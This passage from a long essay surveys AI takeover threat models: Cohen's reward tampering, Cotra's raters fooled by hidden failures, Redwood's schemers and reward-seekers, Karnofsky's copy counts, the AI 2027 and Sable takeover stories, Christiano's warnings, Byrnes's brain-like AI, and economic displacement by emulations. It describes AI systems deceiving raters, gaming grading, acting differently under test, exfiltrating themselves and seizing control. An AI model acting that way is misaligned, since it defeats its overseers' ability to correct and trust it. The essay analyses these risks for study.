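5. An agent with enough possible actions could probably find some way to secure its reward against everyone else, which in practice means taking over the world.

6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. Here the contest is over energy, which people want for things like growing food.

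Cohen doesn't expect the agent to start with small acts of tampering, because people would notice and switch it off, ending its reward. He therefore doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over. A strong enough agent would seize control and then keep protecting the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen as saying that the agent could always use more energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors". An article by the researchers in The Decoder concludes that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

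Developers might try to correct the agent by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button that marks the reward as invalid. But then a slightly longer proximal explanation would fit, namely that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough such exceptions could make the proximal explanation too complicated for the agent to consider.

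He is more pessimistic about using other advanced agents as guards. If the guards also want to control their rewards, the strongest agent can offer them maximum reward forever in return for staying out of its way. This objection wouldn't apply to guards with other aims, or to guards that didn't believe the offer.

### What another unit of energy is worth

The claim that the agent would always want more energy is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose an agent controls its reward, gets 1 point a day, and cares about the next million days (about 2,700 years). A disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending its reward at the start, so its expected loss is 1,000 points. Each unit of energy it uses for defence removes 90 percent of the remaining risk.

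| Units spent | Remaining risk | Points gained from the last unit, million-day horizon | Points gained from the last unit, five-day horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 0.00045 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 9 | 0.000045 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | 0.0000045 |

As with the machine that keeps inspecting its 32 paperclips, the gain never reaches zero, so an agent that gives up no reward to obtain energy always takes another unit, even with a five-day horizon. The horizon matters if the agent must give up a day's reward for each unit. An agent with a million-day horizon then obtains three units and stops, while one with a five-day horizon obtains none.

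Very patient agents also take only limited energy if they must give up some reward for each unit. With a horizon of a trillion days, the agent would obtain only nine units, because each further unit is worth a tenth of the one before. It would therefore leave people with no energy only if it gave up almost no reward to obtain more, or if it faced risks that were much harder to reduce. Cohen argues for the first possibility on the grounds that nothing in the agent's reward penalizes using energy. That seems right for an agent that has already won, since it has little else to do with the energy. Earlier on, taking energy from people would considerably reduce the reward the agent could expect, because they could still fight back.

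A short horizon also makes seizing control less attractive. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 points a day, while seizing control takes 100 days without reward and then yields 1 point a day. If success is certain, seizing control yields more reward only when the agent's horizon is longer than 1,000 days. If it succeeds 95 percent of the time and failure yields nothing, the horizon must be longer than 1,900 days. Below a 90 percent chance of success, no horizon is long enough. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave the way he fears.

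A more basic objection is that training by reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. The researcher Alex Turner makes this objection in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Cohen's interviewer illustrates it with a breeder who keeps the best-performing dog from each litter. After many generations, the dogs perform very well without knowing about the selection process.

Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of new games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that it can tamper with that evidence. He also doubts that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. His reply is convincing for agents that learn each new task from a score, but weaker for language-model agents, which usually learn their task from an instruction.

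### Training that rewards apparent success

Ajeya Cotra applied the worry to systems more like today's in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to do a wide range of work on a computer, using people's ratings of the results as rewards. The company is racing its competitors, and its main safety measure is to reward behaviour that looks good and penalise behaviour that looks bad.

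The raters sometimes make mistakes. Suppose Alex runs an experiment that fails. An honest report gets 6 out of 10, but a report that hides the failure gets 9 because the rater doesn't notice. Whenever this happens, training pushes Alex a little away from honesty and towards doing whatever earns a high rating, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". If the raters catch a false report and penalise it, Alex may learn to be honest or to hide failures from those raters more carefully.

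Like Bostrom's seed AI, Alex has good reason to behave well while people can still correct it. Cotra then supposes that many copies of Alex take over most research, working faster than anyone can follow. If Alex wants reward, it can now get more by controlling the process that issues it, and if it wants something else, it no longer needs people's approval. Cotra considers this outcome likely if developers add no specific countermeasures, so a good countermeasure could prevent it.

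Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* examines which motives would score well enough to survive such training. A reward-seeker wants reward for its own sake. A schemer wants something else in the long run and seeks reward only so that developers will keep and deploy it. A system could also have a mix of other motives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. All of these would look much the same during training. A schemer has to take the extra step of reasoning that good scores serve its long-term goal, and training might gradually remove this step if the system never had to use it. Redwood Research sees this as a reason to expect reward-seekers, but calls the outcome far from certain.

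Reward-seekers belong to a wider group that Redwood Research calls fitness-seekers, systems that want reward or something closely tied to being selected by training. A reward-seeker in the usual sense cares about the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Another type cares only about the credit that training gives to a single action. Many training methods calculate this credit as the "return",

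G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A third type, the influence-seeker, wants to shape how the deployed system behaves and will give up reward for that.

The length of an episode matters for the same reason the horizon does in Cohen's argument. A system that gets its reward after building one piece of software has little time to take over anything, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have years. Takeover would be harder still for a system that cares only about the credit for one action, because it would have to take over with that action alone or get its other actions to contribute.

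Reward-seekers also have a weakness that Cotra's story leaves out. Developers can have one copy watch another and reward it for reporting misbehaviour, so the watcher has a reason not to hide it. Redwood Research expects this to work until attacks become too subtle for people to recognise, or until the watched copy can persuade or trick its watcher.

Developers could also offer a system real control over its own reward inside an isolated test. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would probably take it, revealing that it seeks reward. But if developers then train against this behaviour, they may get a system that distrusts such offers or an influence-seeker that is harder to detect. They could avoid this by not deploying any system that fails the test, but a company in a close race may not want to wait.

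### Carlsmith's probabilities

Cotra describes one path in detail, whereas Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of the whole chain. His six premises cover the period to 2070, and he gave them these conditional probabilities.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation becomes feasible | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
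| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent, which was Carlsmith's estimate in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. He called the original figure "highly-unstable" and hoped it would help people see where they disagree.

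If the first two premises in the table were certain and the others stayed the same, the total would be about 10 percent. Faster progress in AI can therefore double the estimate without any new evidence about alignment. Raising the third premise to 80 percent would double it again. Carlsmith and people who expect almost certain disaster disagree mostly about that premise and about whether people could correct a system that had started to seek power.

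### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that AI systems only as able as a skilled person could defeat humanity through their numbers, though a single one could not. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company with enough computers to train the first human-level system could also run many copies of it. Drawing on an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

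The calculation divides the computation used in training by the computation one copy uses in a year. For example, suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies.

If each copy needed ten times as much computation because it reasoned at length before acting, there would be 32 million copies. The estimate depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs, but even 32 million would be a very large workforce.

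Karnofsky expects the copies to grow in number by earning money, renting more computers and finding ways to run on less computing power. People could still switch the computers off, so copies that wanted to take over would need somewhere safe. They might persuade, deceive, threaten or pay people to rent property for them, or they might stay on a company's own servers and appear to do useful work. From a modest protected site, they could then buy more property and build factories.

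Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that the systems coordinate against humanity for some unexplained reason, and then considers whether they could win. The estimate therefore supports the claim that AI could be capable enough for takeover, but doesn't address whether training would give it a reason to attempt one. If the systems did coordinate, a balance of power between companies might not protect people, because rival companies' systems would be a safeguard only if they remained loyal to their owners, or at least opposed to one another.

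### Two takeover stories

Two detailed scenarios from 2025 combine these elements into a sequence of events. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, draws on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, according to the introduction quoted in Manuel's forum post of the same name. It has two endings, and the AI takes over in the one where the leading company keeps racing.

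In that ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain hands its programming over to its AI systems, and then most of its AI research. A rival Chinese company catches up partly by stealing a model. One of OpenBrain's later systems develops aims of its own. OpenBrain finds evidence of this but keeps using the system because it fears losing its lead. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it. Officials come to trust the successor's advice, and the US government gives it a role in the military and the economy.

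It then gets factories, because the United States and China each let their AI systems direct the rapid building of robots to avoid falling behind. The two countries' systems negotiate a peace agreement that secretly serves the machines, and the new system that enforces it controls both sides. It kills people with biological weapons only after the robot economy can manage without them. Until then, it has obtained almost everything with permission. In the other ending, the company returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and a small group of officials and executives keeps control.

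*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a story with much more theft. A company has a new model called Sable reason about hard mathematical problems for many hours on a huge number of chips. Sable comes to want things its developers didn't intend and hides this from them. After the company deploys it, Sable obtains a copy of itself outside the company's control, along with computing power and money. Many of the people who help it don't know whom they are working for.

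Sable still needs human industry, so it can't kill everyone yet. It causes an epidemic that leaves society short of workers and dependent on AI for treatments. Governments and companies respond by giving AI more computers and building more robots, and this machinery later replaces people. Sable then develops far more advanced technology, and its expanding industry finally makes the Earth uninhabitable.

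In both stories, the AI has to become self-sufficient before it removes people. Competition between governments makes this possible in *AI 2027*, and a disaster makes it possible in the book. Neither story is likely to happen exactly as written, since each added detail makes it less probable. They are more useful for finding places where people could intervene than as predictions. For example, *AI 2027* would go differently if OpenBrain stopped using a system it had good reason to distrust, and better control of computing power could stop the events in the book early on.

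A guest on 80,000 Hours says many employees of leading AI companies expect something like *AI 2027*, although there is plenty of disagreement inside those companies. Their expectation is a good reason to take the scenario seriously, but they have no special knowledge of how governments would react or how quickly factories could produce robots.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a warning with a much shorter timescale than Carlsmith's. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen.

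*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) describes Christiano's opening lecture in Toronto, which began with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if people couldn't keep the environment habitable.

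Christiano puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a week after the first lecture, he says the risk over the next year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. A steady 10 percent a year would add up to 27 percent over three years, and a coin flip would require about 21 percent a year. The figures are still compatible, because the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

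Christiano is concerned first about how fast AI is advancing. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course, and Constantin reports that he points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. Christiano's next argument is close to Cotra's. As Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'*, training rewards a model for a high score whether or not it has helped anyone, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example is a British government test in which an AI agent deceived the maintainer of a software project.

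Tests may not reveal the problem in time. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano says that systems can notice a test and change their behaviour. He also expects a system that resisted control to recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between people. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

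Christiano thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its work. He acknowledges that few people share this view. According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

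His percentages are personal judgements, without a calculation like Carlsmith's table to support them. They don't have to be exact to support acting soon, since even a 1 percent risk per year would be enormous. But the case for expecting takeover depends on training producing goals that conflict with ours.

### Whether language models learn to be helpful

Many people think language models are unlikely to end up with such goals. Before developers reward it for anything, a language model has learned a great deal about what people mean and value from human writing. When developers then reward it for helping, the easiest change may be to make it act like the helpful people it has read about. Unlike the fixed-goal grid controller, such a model wouldn't need a term in a formula to know that it mustn't cut off a village to improve its statistics.

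This is a serious reply because a language-model agent starts with a good idea of what people want, whereas Cohen's agent has to work it out from a numerical reward. But the reply applies only to systems that start from human writing, and the researcher Steven Byrnes expects some brain-like designs to behave worse without that start.

People who expect takeover answer that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. An actor can play a devoted nurse without becoming one, and human writing also includes many liars. They also consider helpfulness during training weak evidence of motive, for the reason Bostrom gave in describing the treacherous turn. In Field's report, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton similarly distinguishes giving answers people like from pursuing the goals they intended. The more developers train a model on difficult tasks with automatic scoring, the more chances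 it has to learn the difference between scoring well and helping.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, concludes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome. The first claim would need strong evidence. Flawed rewards give a model some reason to depart from helpfulness, but how far it departs depends on how often the flaws appear and how developers respond to them. Redwood Research notes that inoculation prompting can help well-meaning models score almost as well as reward-seekers. In this technique, developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable in that exercise, so that doing it is less likely to teach the model to disregard their wishes elsewhere.

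A safe model also may not need to be much like a person, a question that Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, took up in a December 2025 talk. A model with strange motives could still be safe if it reliably followed instructions in every situation where it had the power to do serious harm. This standard is lower than sharing human values, but it is still demanding because developers can't test the model beforehand with a real opportunity to take over.

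Experts still disagree strongly about whether current human institutions can align superintelligence. In an August 2026 debate transcribed by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said they could not, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, indicated strong disagreement. But according to Reed (2026), Irving thinks that the AI companies' plans might work and that compelling evidence for them is missing. That evidence would have to come from cases where a model could score better by letting people down and had information indicating that this was unlikely to be discovered.

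## Copied brains and brain-like designs

A language model gets whatever human aims it has from text. A brain emulation would start with the aims of the person it copied. A brain-like AI would not be a copy of anyone, so it might not care about people. In the best-known emulation scenario, people lose their wages to copies that are not hostile to them, while in the brain-like scenario a small research group suddenly produces a superintelligence that does not care about anyone.

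### Hanson's model of growth and wages

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), used a standard model of economic growth to ask what happens once machines can do human jobs. The machines could be ordinary AI or "uploads", an older name for emulations. The economy's output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is other capital such as factories, roads and education. The exponents give the effect of each input. With α = 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour adds about 0.25 percent to output. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines that can replace them.

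At first a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Eventually machine workers become cheap enough to pay for themselves. Investors then build more of them until another one earns no more than any other investment would. People who do the same work have to accept the same pay, so

wage = (I + d) × P

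where P is the price of a computer that can do one person's work, I is the interest rate, and d is the rate at which that price falls. The owner needs to recover d because the computer loses value as cheaper ones appear. For an emulation, P is roughly the price of the hardware for one copy, since copying the software costs almost nothing.

Suppose the hardware costs $50,000 and its price halves every two years, which makes d about 35 percent a year. Investors in a fast-growing economy would want a high return, say 50 percent. The wage is then about $42,000 a year. Two years later it is $21,000, and after eight years it is about $2,600. If a person needs $3,000 a year for food, a full-time job no longer pays for it, but the same wage still covers an emulation's only needs, hardware and electricity.

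Output grows much faster at the same time, because the economy can now manufacture its own workers. Hanson assumed that the population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, with α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. Growth before machine workers is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 percent a year.

Afterwards labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, so its exponent joins theirs:

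(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 percent a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of workers doubles faster, about every ten months, so each worker produces and earns less and less.

In a more gradual version, computers take over one type of job after another. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile of difficulty for machines as in one at the 25th. Hanson calculates that computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three-quarters in four years if output per person grew by 22 percent a year. Wages would eventually fall unless some jobs gave people an advantage that grew without limit, or customers kept paying extra for a human. A diner might want a human waiter as a mark of status, and wages for such work could rise with the economy.

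Hanson meant his numbers to be conservative, and in one respect they are. When he let technology improve with experience, lowering the exponent for human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. But the model also assumes that investors can build any number of machines instantly, and it leaves out new kinds of jobs. Hanson supported the high growth rates with a projection from economic history. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He stressed that this was very uncertain, and in 2026 the world economy still takes about two decades to double. The wage argument requires only a machine that can do nearly every job and keeps getting cheaper, so it doesn't depend on that date.

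### Who would own the resources

Most of the copies would be poor. Each would earn about what its hardware costs, so the wealth would go to whoever owns the hardware, factories and land. Most of the economy's energy and materials would still go to running copies, because there would be so many of them.

People can do well in Hanson's model if they keep a fixed share of capital. In the example above, someone with $100,000 of capital earns $50,000 a year. If she spends $5,000 and reinvests the rest, her capital grows as fast as the economy, and after eight years she can spend about $180,000 a year. If she spends the whole return, her income stays at $50,000, which is plenty as long as food stays cheap, but her share of the economy falls over those eight years to about a thirty-seventh of what it was. Someone who owns no capital has only the wage of $2,600.

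When a reader, Joe Jenkins, asked why the model assumed that machine workers would be slaves, Hanson (1998) replied that it didn't, and that the results were the same whoever owned them. A copy that owned itself would still have to compete with other copies for work. Jenkins also doubted that minds would tolerate thousands of copies of themselves, but added that one willing person would be enough.

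Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society that might result. Hanson assumes that emulations, or "ems", arrive before other kinds of AI with similar abilities, and that the economy then doubles about once a month. Most ems are copies of a few hundred very productive people, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. Ems crowd into a few dense cities, while ordinary people live elsewhere in retirement on investments, pensions and property. People who have none of these and no charity to rely on could starve.

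An economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so even a tiny share of it could make a retired person rich. But an em that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person experiences a thousand years in each calendar year. People's property rights would have to survive centuries of politics as experienced by the ems, who would be most of the population. Ems might respect those rights because they relied on the same laws to protect their own property. It is reasonable to hope they would do so for the first few months, but there is little historical evidence that a small, idle and very slow class of owners could keep its property through what the ems experienced as centuries.

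This scenario can happen even if no emulation has a misaligned goal. A copy of a conscientious accountant works long hours to pay for its hardware, as the original might have worked to pay the rent. Better training methods wouldn't help the people such copies replace, who would need limits on copying or a share of the capital.

### Copies that act as one organism

Hanson's argument works even if every copy looks after itself. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

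Much of a superorganism's advantage comes from deleting copies freely, which an emulation that wanted to go on living would resist. A firm could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy of that state whenever a short task came in, and delete the copy when it finished, so no copy would ever be tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also teach the same subject to a thousand copies in different ways, keep the best one as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

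Once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, even a small productivity advantage lets one lineage of emulations displace the others. Suppose an hour of hardware costs $1 and an ordinary emulation earns $1 in that hour. A lineage that gets 20 percent more work out of the same hour can pay up to $1.20 for it. As the lineage multiplies, it bids up the price of hardware, and emulations that still earn $1 an hour can no longer afford to run.

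The argument depends on some people agreeing to this life. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. That is weak evidence that they would agree to be deleted every hour. But employers could choose whom to copy, and they would need very few volunteers. Other volunteers might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

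Governments could ban such practices, but a country that allowed them might grow much faster than its neighbours. It might also be more ready to go to war. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but also kills 90 percent of the attacker's own population. Individuals who cared about their own survival would find this appalling, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

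Superorganisms might also make peace easier. Two hostile states could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory, then restore every inspector to an earlier saved state so that none carried secrets home. These teams could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or on reckless changes to emulations. Shulman notes that the same methods could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship. He therefore suggests choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, since their character could spread through billions of copies.

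In an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the idea to intelligent software in general. Companies already start and delete copies of language-model agents without needing the agents' agreement, so those agents have much of this advantage.

### A learning algorithm nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects danger from brain-like AI rather than from emulations. He made this argument in two essays in June 2025, the second of which is *Foom & Doom 2* ("foom" is slang for a sudden jump in AI ability). He expects researchers to discover how the brain learns and to build a new AI that learns the same way from scratch.

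Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole body have to fit into about 25,000 genes, so the algorithm can't be extremely complicated. Yet people with essentially the same brains as Stone Age hunters invented farming, mathematics and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that language models don't have it.

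He thinks it would need very little hardware, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train an AI with human ability and run it at human speed. Training would take about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest language models of 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this, so watching a few giant data centres would do little to control it.

Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It is hard to get such a program to the level of a good human player, but taking it far beyond any human then requires little more than extra training. A language model, by contrast, gets its early abilities easily from human writing, but improving it further is harder.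 Once an AI could learn as a person does, developers could run it a hundred times faster and let a million copies share what they learned.

Byrnes therefore estimates that this kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in no time at all. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, this jump doesn't require AI to redesign itself. It could happen before the developers had released anything, in a world with few defences and huge numbers of chips already in use. The new system could then seize whatever weaker systems had left unprotected, or outbid others for it. Byrnes expects it to need very little preparation before it could manage without people.

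### Why it would be ruthless

The brain-like design Byrnes has in mind is a form of reinforcement learning with three parts. One predicts what would happen after each possible action, another (the "critic") estimates how much reward would follow, getting better with experience, and a third (the "actor") chooses the action. A piece of code issues the reward, much as hunger and pain do in people. Because the critic scores every plan, the system's motives depend much more directly on reward than a language model's do.

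Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. A system without social instincts learns from watching him that queuing leads to ice cream. This doesn't make it want to queue, or want Ahmed to have a nice day. It treats Ahmed's feelings as facts it can use to get what it wants. For the same reason, a system penalized for lying would probably learn to avoid getting caught.

People also learn from reward, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He guesses that these instincts would take dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, and he is trying to work out what that code is. Until somebody does, he expects a brain-like AI to be friendly only while being friendly serves its goals.

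Language models are different, in his view, because they learn mainly by imitation. During the first stage of training, a model trained on text in which a certain word follows a sentence becomes more likely to produce that word itself. It picks up kind behaviour along with everything else people write, without needing a motive. Nothing in the brain works like this, since hearing a word doesn't send the tongue a command to say it.

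Byrnes estimates that language models owe about 99 percent of their skill to imitation. He illustrates this with invented figures for the chance that a model produces a certain difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 percent after imitation, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning. Imitation supplies about 156 of the 164 doublings in this chance, or 95 percent. But the last eight, from reinforcement learning, turn a model that almost always fails into a useful one, so counting doublings may understate how much reinforcement learning shapes a model's behaviour. Byrnes agrees that more reinforcement learning should make people more worried about language models.

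In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes extends the argument to language models. He asks readers to imagine millions of them in a sealed box for thousands of years with no new human data. To build a new civilisation, as people did, they would have to go on learning and decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks this could work only if they chose ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this selection would remove the kindness they had copied from people. He concludes that language models will either never reach superintelligence or become ruthless on the way.

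A commenter on that essay objects that a model could imitate how people learn and invent, including their social instincts, and would then decide which ideas to keep as a human would. Byrnes replies that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of study, but not how that person changes in between, at least when the subject is missing from their training data. Experiments could test this claim. Until they do, the argument that improved language models must become ruthless is considerably weaker than the same argument about systems that never imitated anyone.

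### Objections to a sudden jump

Byrnes takes the cortex as proof that important learning methods remain undiscovered. This is his main response to the objection that someone would probably have found such a powerful method by now, given how much money companies spend on AI. He also says that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, can go unnoticed for a long time, and that many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to find.

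Another objection is that technology usually improves gradually, and Paul Christiano has made a similar argument for years. Developers can use speed, scale and copying to make up for a system's weaknesses before AI reaches human level, so weaker versions should be earning money and changing the world well before superintelligence arrives. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires some obstacle that takes years to remove, and he can't see what it would be once the algorithm works. He also doubts that weaker systems would offer much protection, because a far more capable one could still outcompete them. His answer is plausible if one discovery supplies almost all of the capability, but if the brain relies on many separate tricks, finding them one at a time would be such an obstacle.

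The hardware estimate is also open to doubt. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. An AI that stored one byte for each would need 100 terabytes of memory, about 3,000 times what a 32-gigabyte graphics card holds. Byrnes could still be right if the algorithm needs to store far fewer numbers than the brain has connections, but nobody knows whether it does.

Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about solving the problem. He thinks programmers will be able to write the reward themselves, whereas evolution could shape people's desires only indirectly. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about results, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend. Even so, in February 2026 he put the chance of disaster at 90 percent.

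By then he had changed his mind slightly about language models. He no longer said they would "plateau", because they might keep improving at many things but never match people at others. He admitted their progress would probably have surprised him, and had no firm view on whether they could take over the world. But he still expected a new kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two, and thought catastrophe or utopia would probably come before mass unemployment.

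### Where the two technologies stand in 2026

The emulation scenario assumes that engineers can scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a working simulation, and run it for less than a person's wage. Shulman cites a 2008 technical roadmap whose estimates suggest this might be possible by mid-century, but nobody is close to emulating a person. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. An emulation also needs to reproduce how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with learning, which a wiring diagram doesn't show.

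The scenario in *The Age of Em* also depends on emulations arriving before other AI that can do the same work, which now looks unlikely. Hanson's wage model would still apply if other AI came first, because it covers any machine that can replace a worker. But other AI wouldn't necessarily have human motives, so people might face falling wages and misaligned systems at the same time.

The brain-like scenario assumes that the missing algorithm exists, that it is simple and takes little computing power to run, and that language models don't reach superintelligence first. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that it would take another 5 to 25 years, and nobody has yet demonstrated such an algorithm. Meanwhile, the length of tasks that language models can do has grown quickly. Byrnes said in February that they were much better at tasks that take people minutes or hours than at those that take days or weeks.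 At the time, tests by the evaluation organisation METR suggested that the best models could handle tasks that take a person several hours, and perhaps as many as fourteen, though the tests were becoming too easy for them. Byrnes says that language models will never, for example, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help.

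## Many competing systems, none of which plans a takeover

In Hanson's wage model, people lose their income to copies that wish them no harm. Several writers have argued that people could similarly lose land, energy and political influence to AI systems that each do roughly what somebody asked. In this view, the whole population of AI systems, together with the firms that run on them, perpetuates itself, even though a single system may last only a few months before a better one replaces it. Firms that reinvest their profits grow faster than firms that spend them on people, so they gradually buy up more of the available resources.

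### Moravec's long retirement

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the idea in evolutionary terms in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. People pass on culture as well as genes, and they increasingly use machines to store and process that culture. He expected machines to eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, so that culture could continue without human bodies. He called this a "genetic takeover".

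*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a hypothetical economy in which robots run farming and manufacturing while people earn their living by serving and entertaining one another. Today some of the money for those services comes from customers who work on farms and in factories. Once these customers have lost their jobs, money flows into the robot industries and hardly any comes back, because robots don't buy people's services. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

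Moravec saw two ways for the money to return to people. Shareholders can keep collecting and spending dividends after the last worker has left. Everyone else can vote for an income funded by taxes on the robot companies. He suggested gradually lowering the retirement age until the state pension started at birth. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Robots would have no vote, and lawmakers would build corporate law directly into the companies' software.

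Moravec noticed some weaknesses in this arrangement. A community that taxes too heavily drives its companies elsewhere and loses the revenue. Companies that compete for human customers also develop better and better models of human psychology, until they can steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". And the arrangement covers only the Earth. Among the companies and former humans who had moved into space, he expected neighbours to consume anyone who fell behind, taking their materials and energy.

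Moravec's 1998 book *Robot* describes the danger more bluntly, and *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the passage at length. When a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. But he added that no real market is completely free, and that taxes could support people in style, perhaps for a long while. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, found the book alarming, while The Futurist (1999) presented it as a forecast of a "long, idyllic retirement". Both readings are fair, because the outcome depends on whether voters can keep taxing companies that are much cleverer than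 they are.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

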